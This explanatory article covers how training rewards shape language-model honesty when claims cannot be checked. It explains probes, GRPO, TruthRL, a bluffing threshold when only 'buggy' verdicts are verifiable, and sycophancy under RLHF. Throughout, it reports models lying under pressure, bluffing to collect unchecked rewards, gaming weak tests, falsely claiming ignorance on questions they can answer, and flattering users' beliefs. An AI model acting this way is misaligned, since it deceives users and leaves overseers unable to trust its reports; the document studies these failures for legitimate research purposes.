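# Honesty Rewards for Claims That Cannot Be Checked

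## Which claims can an honesty reward check?

An honesty reward is a score that developers give a large language model during training to make it say what it believes. The model first learns to write, and gains most of its knowledge, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. In later stages of training, developers change how it behaves by asking it questions, scoring its answers, and adjusting it so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

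A claim is simple to score when the developer already has the correct answer. For example, a program can compare a model's figure for the boiling point of ethanol with a reference value. The program has no such value for a claim that a tax is unfair or a prediction of war within fifteen years, so a human or AI judge has to score the answer by how good it looks. An *outcome-checked reward* is a score computed from a known answer, a test or an observed event, while an *approval reward* reflects how much a judge likes the answer.

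### Honesty and truthfulness

An honest speaker says what they believe, and a truthful speaker says what is true. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), a paper on training models to admit ignorance, takes this distinction from earlier work by Evans and colleagues. The two properties can come apart in both directions. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia:

| | Says what it believes | Says something else |
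|---|---|---|
| **Believes "Canberra" (true)** | "Canberra": honest and truthful | "Sydney": a lie |
| **Believes "Sydney" (false)** | "Sydney": honest, but false | "Canberra": a lie that happens to be true |

A grader with an answer key can check whether a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, but not whether the model believes it. The grader gives full marks to a true answer the model doesn't believe, and it fails sincere errors along with lies.

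*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. It puts a model under pressure to state a falsehood, for instance while drafting a press statement, and in separate conversations asks about the same fact three times in neutral terms. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's consistent neutral answer, whether or not the statement is true. Accuracy depends on whether the neutral answer matches the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Those models are old now, but the result is reason enough not to treat a high score on a factual quiz as a sign of honesty. Comparing a model's statements with its beliefs doesn't require knowing the truth, so the method could in principle extend to opinions, but the benchmark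 excludes all questions whose answers are subjective or widely disputed.

The table also assumes that the model has a belief to match or contradict, and often it may not. Ren and colleagues recorded "no belief" when a model's neutral answers disagreed with each other or showed no knowledge, and did not count such cases as lies. *Alignment for Honesty* speculates that when a common model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it is more likely to have made something up than to have learned a falsehood. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), an essay that argues from existing studies, calls this "bullshit", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. The wrong answer "Sydney" could be a lie, a sincere error or an improvisation, and the text would look the same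 in each case.

### What counts as a model's belief

Researchers who want to tell these cases apart need some way to find the belief, and they have used at least three.

The simplest check is to ask a model the same question repeatedly and see whether its answer stays the same. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) drew twenty answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the model's default answer as its confidence. This share closely tracked correctness from question to question, but it was too high overall because models also repeat their mistakes.

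Another approach is to test a wider range of behaviour. If a model holds that an event is 70% likely, that number should predict the probability it states, how it bets on the event, and what decisions it recommends. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this with 500 cases in each of three settings. The models screened patients for kidney disease, identified the hidden werewolf in a party game, and forecast the results of social science experiments. Smolin and Wilder asked for sixteen different outputs per case, inferred a single hidden number from some of them, and used it to predict the rest. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly around 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and asking for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power. Weak models were much less coherent. So it seems fair to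 say that capable models have something like beliefs, at least for yes-or-no questions like these, but the word is harder to justify for small models.

The remaining approach uses a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. To build a truth probe, researchers feed the model statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe by Bürger and colleagues that reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut statements in Llama-3-8B, a small open model. But a probe may learn to detect something that merely accompanies truth in its training examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early truth probes had trouble with negated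 sentences.

The most important failure here is that probes trained on other kinds of truth can miss sycophantic lies. (*Sycophancy* is shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, without evidence that warrants the shift.) Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, and found that a probe trained on one kind worked well on the others. They then asked a model science questions, asked again with a user who claimed a relevant doctorate and favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. On these cases the probes scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the kinds of falsehood together did well everywhere, so the model did contain the information needed to detect these lies. But training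 that probe required labelled examples of sycophantic lies, and the labels came from questions with known answers.

These measures can also disagree with one another. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases in which a model moving through a small text maze correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then walked into the wall. In the same experiment, a probe read the model's position less precisely after the model had reasoned, but the model's moves became more consistent with the probe's reading. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions that an internal signal should meet to count as a belief. The signal should be accurate where the model has good information, cohere with the model's other beliefs, take the same form across subjects, and influence what the model does. A signal can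 meet each condition to some degree, so whether it counts as a belief is also a matter of degree.

### How a score changes a model

*Reinforcement learning* means training by scores. Given a question, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Training samples several answers, scores them, and slightly adjusts the model's internal settings to make the better-scoring answers more probable and the others less so. This repeats with new questions many thousands of times.

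A widely used version is *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO judges each answer against its own group. From each answer's score it subtracts the group's average and then divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

If a model gives four answers to a sum, one right (score 1) and three wrong (score 0), the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes every word of the right answer more probable in proportion to that advantage, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The update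 doesn't depend on why an answer scored well, so a score from a calculator has the same effect as an equal score from a judge swayed by flattery.

The approval version of this training is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT model. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own answers to some 33,000 prompts. The team used those rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and used its predictions as the score for reinforcement learning.

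The usual formula for a reward model is short. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A lead of 2 points means A should win about 88% of comparisons. Training the reward model picks the scores that best fit the recorded choices, so truth affects the scores only through the people choosing. Sometimes it affects their choices strongly. In an example from Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user asked who the president of South Africa was and preferred the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" to the outdated "Jacob Zuma". On matters of opinion, the judges' own leanings influence the choice instead, and agreeable answers tend to benefit. Liu and colleagues also explain why a small error in the reward model can grow. Training against the reward model searches for high-scoring answers,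 so it tends to find answers that the reward model scores too high. Replacing the human judges with an AI judge makes the comparisons cheaper but doesn't remove this problem.

*Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* replaces the judge with a check. A program compares the final number with the answer key, runs the code against its tests, or looks the fact up in a database. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, says that the program returns the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and makes the training target unambiguous. A model can still game the check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the obvious example of code that passes a weak set of tests without being correct. A check also measures little besides correctness, so Liu and colleagues regard checks and judges as complements.

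### An outcome-checked reward for admitting ignorance

If a right-or-wrong score gives "I don't know" no more than a wrong answer, a model loses nothing by guessing instead of admitting ignorance. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", and trains models with GRPO.

In the paper's example, a group contains two answers, a fabrication and "I don't know". Under a two-way score both get −1, so neither has an advantage and the model learns nothing. Under the three-way score they get −1 and 0, which gives advantages of −1 and +1, and the model shifts towards admitting ignorance. If a correct answer replaces the fabrication, "I don't know" scores lower and the model shifts away from it. The same reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model can't answer and discourages it on others.

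A model that is right with probability *p* has an expected score of 2*p* − 1 if it answers and 0 if it abstains, so answering raises its expected score only when *p* is above one half. Changing the score for abstention to −0.5 lowers that threshold to one quarter, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to three quarters. Wei and colleagues tried all three settings on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter open model. As the score for abstention rose from −0.5 to 0 to +0.5, the model abstained on 15%, 24% and 34% of questions, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16%. The 0 setting did best on their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is not very surprising because that measure also counts an abstention as zero.

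The gain over the untrained model is more informative. With access to retrieved documents, training with the three-way score cut the model's wrong answers on the test set's factual questions from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. The two-way score produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%). On a set of hard questions that almost no method could answer, the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time.

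By the definitions above, this is mostly a reward for truthfulness. The score compares the answer with a key, not with the model's belief, so it penalizes a sincere error as much as a lie. Abstention is the part that concerns honesty, because "I don't know" is a statement about the model's own knowledge, and saying it falsely would score worse than repeated guessing. Wei and colleagues also tried to check that statement directly. They drew 256 answers per question before training, marked a question as unknown to the model if every answer was wrong, and gave +1 for admitting ignorance on those questions. This did slightly worse than the plain three-way score, which they attributed to the check becoming outdated as the model's knowledge changed during training.

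### Sorting claims by what can check them

All of TruthRL's questions came with reference answers. The claims that people want from a model are more varied, and they differ in what a training process could hold them against:

| When a check is possible | Example | What could check it | Score in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | "17 × 23 = 391." | A calculator | Outcome-checked reward |
| Later | "People will land on Mars before 2045." | The event, long after training has ended | Approval reward, for now |
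| In part | "I ran all the tests, and I kept the old function because other files might need it." | A log of commands, for the tests; nothing comparable for the reason | Outcome-checked reward for the tests if someone consults the log; approval reward for the reason |
| Never, against any agreed fact | "It is wrong to keep elephants in zoos." "I enjoy puzzles like this one." | Nothing that both sides of a dispute would accept | Approval reward |

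The last column gives the default, which a developer can change with some effort. For example, a forecast about last year's election already has an outcome, and *scoring rules* can reward well-judged probabilities once an event has happened. A log of commands helps only if someone connects it to the score. Whether a claim can be checked depends on the training set-up as well as the claim, so even an ordinary fact goes unchecked if the developer has no answer key for it.

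Many claims probably fall outside the first row. Contractors classed about 15% of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model as question answering, 46% as open-ended writing and 11% as brainstorming. These figures date from 2022 and describe tasks, not single claims. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of newer scoring methods, still describes the "vast majority of real-world tasks" as ones a program cannot check.

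That survey concerns *rubrics*, a common compromise between verifiable rewards and approval rewards. The developer breaks a good answer into criteria, an AI judge marks each as met or unmet, and the score is a weighted sum of the marks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) calls such rewards "semi-verifiable". How verifiable they are depends on the criteria. Someone can look up whether an answer "gives the correct maximum dose", but a criterion like "shows appropriate concern" still rewards the judge's approval, just on a narrower question. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, warn that rubric judges are often imprecise and that their criteria stay fixed, so a model in training can learn to satisfy the judge without improving.

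Rubrics are still a useful reminder that many opinions contain factual claims. One example is "The city should end its rent cap, because construction has halved since the cap came in." Building permits can settle whether construction halved. Evidence can also help determine whether the cap caused the fall, though that is harder. Only the "should" depends on how much weight one gives present tenants relative to future ones, which no record can settle. A developer could give the claim about construction an outcome-checked reward and leave the rest to a judge, rather than score the whole sentence by approval.

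The class of checkable claims can also grow. Checking a mathematical proof used to require a human referee. Programs such as Lean and Isabelle now verify a proof step by step once someone has written it in their formal language, though a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists proof checking alongside code tests as a standard source of verifiable rewards. Language models have widened the class further by recognising when two differently worded answers agree. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes verifiers of this kind for mathematical expressions, and TruthRL depended on one to reward free-form factual answers. When Wei and colleagues replaced that verifier with a simple rule, the model in training learned to abstain on nearly everything.

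Developers have good reason to keep trying to make more claims checkable. *What Broke & Why* advises making a task verifiable if at all possible, and most of the book's tasks were included partly because a program could score them. No comparable tool has appeared for checking the "should" in the sentence about rent, or the model's reason for keeping the old function.

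## What does training teach when only one of two answers can be checked?

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a short program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it can give a counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong result, and a computer can run the program to confirm it. The answer "correct" has no comparable check, because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. So the developer can give an outcome-checked reward for "buggy" but has to decide how to reward "correct" without such a check.

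*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what reinforcement learning does in this situation. The model receives a fixed reward *b* whenever it answers "correct", and a reward *r* when it answers "buggy" and gives a counterexample that the checker accepts. If the counterexample fails, it receives nothing. Some reward for "correct" is hard to avoid, since without one the model would have no incentive to give that answer even for a flawless program. But the model then also receives *b* for calling a broken program correct. Bottman and Oblomkov call that answer a *bluff*, and "buggy" with a counterexample an *attempt*. On a broken program, a bluff is always rewarded, while an attempt is rewarded only if the counterexample works.

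One program was supposed to compute the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression, a + (n − 1) × d, but the researchers changed the 1 to a 2. One counterexample is the fifth term of a progression that starts at 1 and goes up by 2. It should be 9, but the altered program returns 7. Before reinforcement learning, the most probable answer from a 3-billion-parameter coding model was that the program was correct, but 3 of 8 randomly sampled answers contained a valid counterexample, so training could have made either answer more common.

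### The simple threshold

Let *p* be the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepts. On a buggy program, a bluff earns *b* and an attempt earns *pr* on average. Bottman and Oblomkov trained with GRPO, which scores each answer against the others in its group. If a group of *n* answers contains *k* bluffs and *n* − *k* attempts, its expected average score is (*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*)/*n*. Subtracting that average gives

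advantage of a bluff = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

advantage of an attempt = k/n × (pr − b)

Both fractions are positive in any group that contains both kinds of answer, so the direction of the update depends only on whether *pr* is larger than *b*. Attempts should become more common when

pr / b > 1

One of the models could prove its answer with probability *p* = 0.66. With *b* = 1, *r* must exceed 1/0.66, or about 1.52, for training to favor attempts over bluffs. Equal rewards therefore teach this model to bluff. In a group with two bluffs and six attempts, the expected average reward at *r* = 1 is 0.745, so a bluff has an advantage of about +0.26 and an attempt about −0.09. At *r* = 2 the average is 1.24, and the advantages become −0.24 and +0.08. The required *r* falls as the model gets better at proving its answers, and a model that succeeded 90% of the time would need only *r* > 1.11.

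This calculation and the training runs both leave out standard GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that the division would lower the threshold on one of their models to about *r* = *b*, but they did not train a model with it.

### The pull of the programs that really are correct

The training set also contains correct programs. On these, answering "correct" earns *b*, while answering "buggy" earns nothing because no valid counterexample exists. Each update on a correct program makes the model more likely to answer "correct", and some of that increase carries over to buggy programs.

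To include this effect, let *h* be the probability that the model calls a given program buggy. On average, the program's group pushes the model towards "buggy" in proportion to *h*(1 − *h*) times the difference in reward between the two answers. The factor *h*(1 − *h*) is one quarter when the model is evenly split and zero when it always gives the same verdict, since identical verdicts leave nothing to compare. The difference in reward is *pr* − *b* on a buggy program and −*b* on a correct one.

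Now add up *h*(1 − *h*) over the buggy programs and call the total W(buggy), and do the same for W(correct). Let *s* measure how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. The total push towards "buggy" on the buggy programs is then proportional to

W(buggy) × (p̃r − b) − s × W(correct) × b

where *p̃* is the success rate averaged with the same weights, so that programs on which the model is undecided count most. This is positive exactly when

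p̃r / b > 1 + κ, with κ = s × W(correct) / W(buggy)

κ (kappa) is the pull of the correct programs. For the coding model, W(correct)/W(buggy) was 1.04 and *s* was 0.89, so κ ≈ 0.92. With this κ, *b* = 1, and a weighted success rate of 0.66, *r* would have to exceed about 2.9 for honesty to rise from the first step, compared with 1.52 under the simple rule.

The pull fades during training. Once the model consistently calls the correct programs correct, W(correct) falls towards zero and κ falls with it, which leaves the simple threshold. The fuller condition is therefore needed to predict how a run starts, but the simple threshold is enough to predict where it ends if the model is still making attempts by then. The derivation assumes small updates and replaces the links between individual programs with averages, so it gives only the direction of a step, not its size.

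### Testing the threshold

Most of the training runs used logic puzzles. A puzzle might say that p1 and p2 hold, that p3 follows from p1 and p2 together, and that p4 follows from p3, and then ask whether p4 is derivable. A program can check either answer, using a proof for "derivable" and a complete list of everything that follows from the facts for "underivable". Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately gave a reward of *b* for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, so that "derivable" corresponded to "correct" in the code task. Using puzzles gave them an exact checker and as many examples as they wanted.

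The experiments used one 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with proofs two or three levels deep, two small models on code, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, where the unchecked answer was "I don't know". Some of the logic runs started from a "sharpened" model, which had first been trained with a reward given only for valid proofs and lists, and this raised *p*.

They measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles or buggy programs on which the model gave the right verdict or, in mathematics, the share of problems it answered. A run "survived" if this share ended at 60% or more and "collapsed" if it ended at 20% or less. By the definitions above, a right verdict shows truthfulness, but this measure doesn't show whether the wrong ones were lies.

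| Task and model | p before training | r needed if b = 1 | Every run collapsed at pr/b = | Every run survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two levels | 0.77 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 1.16 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, three levels | 0.66 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | 1.30 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, 3B coding model | 0.735 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
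| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 1.43 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The two right-hand columns give the tested ratios closest to the threshold on each side. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. In the clearest comparison, two versions of one model were trained with the same rewards, with *r* at 1.39 times *b*. That was too little for the version with *p* = 0.66, none of whose three runs survived, but enough for the sharpened version with *p* = 0.77, whose three runs all survived. Sharpening had also settled the model's verdicts on the derivable puzzles, so skill may not explain the whole difference. The code results locate the threshold much less precisely, because runs at ratios between 0.95 and 2 were still recovering when training stopped.

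### The checker and the lottery

Honesty survived in some runs slightly below the threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to *p* rising during training. Because a checker rewards only valid attempts, the model gets better at making them. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the spread of bluffing. If *pr* overtakes *b* while attempts are still common, honesty recovers. If bluffs have crowded out the attempts by then, the model has no successes left to learn from.

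They tested the explanation with a control called the *lottery*. It gives an "underivable" verdict a reward of *r* with probability equal to the starting model's *p*, whether or not the supporting list is valid. At the start, an attempt therefore receives the same average reward under the lottery as under the checker, but the lottery gives no extra reward for improvement.

At a ratio of 0.95 on the two-level puzzles, honesty fell in all four checked runs, to 6% in one of them, and then recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps. In all four lottery runs, it collapsed to 1% or less. The checked models' success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised their ratio from 0.95 to about 1.07. Most of this gain came from the models getting better at the puzzles. Late in training, their attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about 1 of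 those points came from attempting easier puzzles.

In the nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. Bottman and Oblomkov also built a numerical model of the race and recorded its forecast before running the three-level puzzles at a ratio of 0.92. The model predicted a 4% to 13% chance of survival for each checked run and no chance for any lottery run. No run survived, but the checked runs ended at 20% to 47% honest and the lottery runs at 0.2% or less.

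The lottery result suggests a risk with approval rewards. A judge who rewards proofs for how they look, and accepts bad ones as readily as good ones, could match a checker's average score at the start and still give the model no reason to produce better proofs. This is an inference from the control, since none of these runs used a judge.

### The early dip and the ceiling

Just above the threshold, honesty falls before it rises, as the κ term predicts. On the two-level puzzles, runs at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 dropped from 99% honest to between 84% and 94%, then returned to 94% or more. The dip was far deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the coding model called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, 0% at step 30 and 39% at step 100. Stopping that run at step 30 would have made the reward look like a failure.

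Removing the correct programs from the training set makes κ zero, and the dip disappeared in the one run without them. After 10 steps, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when the training set included correct programs. By step 30, however, it also called every correct program buggy. The correct programs cause the dip, but they also teach the model when to answer "correct".

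The same spillover limits how high a developer can usefully set *r*. If *r* is very high, the effect of training on buggy programs outweighs that of training on correct ones, and the model starts to report bugs that don't exist. Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that on code this would happen above a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the two code models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct after training, close to their starting figures of 80% and 74%. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, while catching 93% and 87% of the buggy ones.

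For the coding model, those estimates mean that *r* should be at least roughly 2.9 times *b* to avoid the dip and no more than about 3 times *b* to avoid false alarms, which leaves almost no room between the two. The risk of false alarms is also why a high honesty score can mislead when it covers only one kind of case, since a model that called everything buggy would score 100%. Bottman and Oblomkov point to a similar side effect in work by Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), who trained a model against sycophancy in mathematics. The share of true statements that the model called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

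### Generous, then cut

The race suggests that a developer who wants to end up with a lower *r* could first train the model under the checker with a high *r*, so that it keeps making attempts and gets better at them. The developer could then measure the model's new success rate and lower *r* to a level still above the threshold for the improved model.

On the two-level puzzles, 100 steps at a ratio of 3 raised *p* from 0.77 to 0.87. Bottman and Oblomkov then cut the reward so that the ratio was 0.95 for the original model and 1.06 for the improved one. Over the next 100 steps, honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. Bluffs returned, reaching about 8% of answers on underivable training puzzles, and then declined. When they ran the first phase as a lottery, *p* didn't rise, and after the same cut honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%.

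The three-level result is more impressive because the schedule changed where the runs ended. The sharpening described earlier served as the generous phase. Three runs then continued with rewards that gave the original model a ratio of only 0.92. They stayed at least 67% honest throughout and finished at 78% to 82%. Three runs trained with those rewards from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and finished at 20% to 47%. The evidence for the schedule is still limited, because all the runs that used it at a given depth started from the same generously trained model.

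### What a probe found in the collapsed models

A model that calls nearly everything derivable might still distinguish derivable from underivable puzzles internally but misreport them, or it might have lost the ability to distinguish them. Bottman and Oblomkov looked for evidence with a truth probe. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it separated derivable from underivable two-level puzzles with 99% accuracy, and then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models.

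The probe still ranked the puzzles well. In random pairs of one derivable and one underivable puzzle, it scored the derivable one higher 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. But the underivable puzzles' scores had risen, so with its original cutoff the probe now classed 55% to 98% of them as derivable, in line with the models' answers. In runs where the model ended up honest, the original cutoff still worked.

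The ranking is good evidence that training did not erase the information. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model still represents the truth, and use the result to justify the word "bluffing". But the shifted scores make it hard to say that the model believes one thing and says another. If the cutoff separates what the model takes to be derivable from what it doesn't, many of its estimates moved to the false side, so its answers would be sincere misreports (false statements that match a distorted belief).

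Both findings may have a less interesting explanation, which is that the probe partly detects the verdict the model is about to give. It reads the model's activity at the end of the question, immediately before the verdict. Before training, the verdict and the truth nearly always matched, so a probe fitted then could have learned to detect the coming verdict as well as the truth. If training made the model much more inclined to say "derivable", but slightly less so for underivable puzzles, such a probe would show the same shifted scores and intact ranking. Bottman and Oblomkov did not distinguish between these explanations. A signal must also influence what a model does to be a strong candidate for a belief, and in the collapsed models the surviving distinction had almost no influence on the verdict.

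### Rewards for guessing and for "I don't know"

The same arithmetic applies to the choice between answering a question and admitting ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep making things up partly because the field grades them like students in an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit. Developers use benchmarks to choose models and methods, even though benchmarks aren't training rewards.

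They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, as in TruthRL, and 9 points at 90%.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 questions that stated how answers would be scored. The models abstained more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The study also shows how scoring by accuracy alone discourages caution. They had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but with a stated penalty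 of 1 point it raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

To compare this with the bug-finding reward, add the penalty *λ* to every payment, which changes no comparison within a group. "I don't know" then pays *λ* for certain, a right answer pays 1 + *λ*, and a wrong one pays nothing. So "I don't know" takes the place of the unchecked verdict, with *b* = *λ* and *r* = 1 + *λ*. The condition *pr*/*b* > 1 becomes

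λ < p / (1 − p)

On school mathematics, with *p* = 0.701, the limit is about 2.34. Bottman and Oblomkov found that with the penalty at a quarter of this limit, the model abstained on 1% to 3% of new problems. At four times the limit, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight tries before training. The reward depends on whether the model's answers are correct but not on whether "I don't know" is true, so a penalty meant to stop false claims about the world can cause a collapse into false claims of ignorance.

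Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Abstention as an Action* that this can happen quickly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of easy questions, which it usually got right, and hard questions, which it usually got wrong, chosen so that answering everything lost points on average. Within ten training steps, the typical probability of answering an easy question fell from nearly 100% to under 1%. When forced to answer the easy questions, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. The reward signal from the hard questions had therefore stopped the model from answering the easy ones, much as correct programs shift a model's verdict on buggy ones.

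Their analysis also explains why the model gets stuck. As the probability of answering nears zero, updates to it shrink. The penalty that should keep the model close to its starting point shrinks by the same factor, so it barely pulls the model back. Meanwhile the average score rises towards zero, because a model that doesn't answer loses no points, and the training curve looks like progress. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, stopped answering just as fast and started again only after more than 6,000 steps.

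Rewards for abstaining can work despite these failures. Wei and colleagues' TruthRL, with a penalty of 1, cut wrong answers without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues think this is consistent with the failures, because the penalty is mild and answering TruthRL's training questions probably didn't lose reward on average. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers on mathematics problems without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward and the mix of questions seem to matter more than whether the developer rewards abstention at all.

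Che and colleagues suggest avoiding the choice during training by requiring the model to answer every question and report its confidence. They reward both correctness and well-judged confidence, and withhold low-confidence answers only once the model is in use. In their small model, the share of questions it would answer rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But they read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so they did not test whether a model trained this way would state its confidence honestly in words.

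### How far the threshold reaches

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and for at most 200 steps at a time. Every code result and most of the ratios in the table above come from a single run per setting. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes ended on opposite sides of it. The logic puzzles are synthetic, and the bugs came from changing one detail of a working program. I trust the basic comparison between *pr* and *b* more than any figure for the dip or the ceiling.

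 The comparison follows from how the training works, while those figures depend on measurements from a few small models.

The experimenters also knew which programs had bugs, although the reward did not use that information. They had kept only altered programs that failed a hidden test, so they could count every bluff. A developer using ordinary code would see how often "correct" was rewarded, but not how many of those rewards went to bluffs. Even *p* would be hard to measure, because a failed counterexample could mean that the model missed a real bug or that the program had none. Planting known bugs would help if the model found them about as hard to prove as natural ones.

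The threshold also requires one answer that a checker can confirm. If the question is whether it is wrong to keep elephants in zoos, neither side can offer a counterexample for the checker to run, so training favours whichever answer the judge prefers.

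## Why do human judges reward agreement on matters of opinion?

When judges compare two answers about elephants in zoos, they often prefer the one that sides with the person who asked. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest two reasons. A judge may find an agreeing answer kinder or more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the judge may hold the same belief and prefer the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared belief explains much of the bias, the bias should be strongest when the people who write the questions also judge the answers, but they did not test this.

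One analysis shows how a small bias among judges can become a much larger one in a model. It defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has signalled, so it starts from questions with a right answer. But it measures agreement only by whether an answer sides with the user, so the same arithmetic applies to opinions.

### How training amplifies a small bias

The bias comes from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't. If 62% of judges prefer the agreeing answer, the log-odds of that choice are the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38, or about 0.5. Shapira and colleagues average these log-odds over all such pairs. If the reward model reproduces the judges' choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean score between the agreeing answers and the others. With a 62–38 split, agreeing answers would therefore score about half a point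 higher on average.

This average can differ from a simple majority because log-odds give a lot of weight to strong preferences. Suppose ten answers correct the user. Nine are dull, and each loses to the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The tenth is excellent and wins 99% of the time. Judges then choose agreement in about 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds for agreement are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model scores the corrections higher on average. A few excellent corrections in the comparison data could therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement.

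Next, reinforcement learning adjusts the model towards high scores while a penalty holds it near its starting point. The best possible result of that trade-off has an exact formula:

new probability of an answer = base probability × e^(βr) / Z

Here *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the optimisation, which grows as the penalty for drifting weakens. *Z* is the sum of base probability × e^(βr) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

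Take a model that endorses a user's false belief 40% of the time before this training. Every endorsement scores 1.0, every correction scores 0.5, and β is 2. Endorsements get a weight of 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96 and corrections get 0.6 × e¹ ≈ 1.63. The new share of endorsements is 2.96/(2.96 + 1.63), or about 64%. Stronger optimisation raises it further, although the judges and the reward model stay the same:

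| β | Share of answers that endorse the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 40% |
| 1 | 52% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 4 | 83% |

Shapira and colleagues prove a general condition for when agreement rises:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

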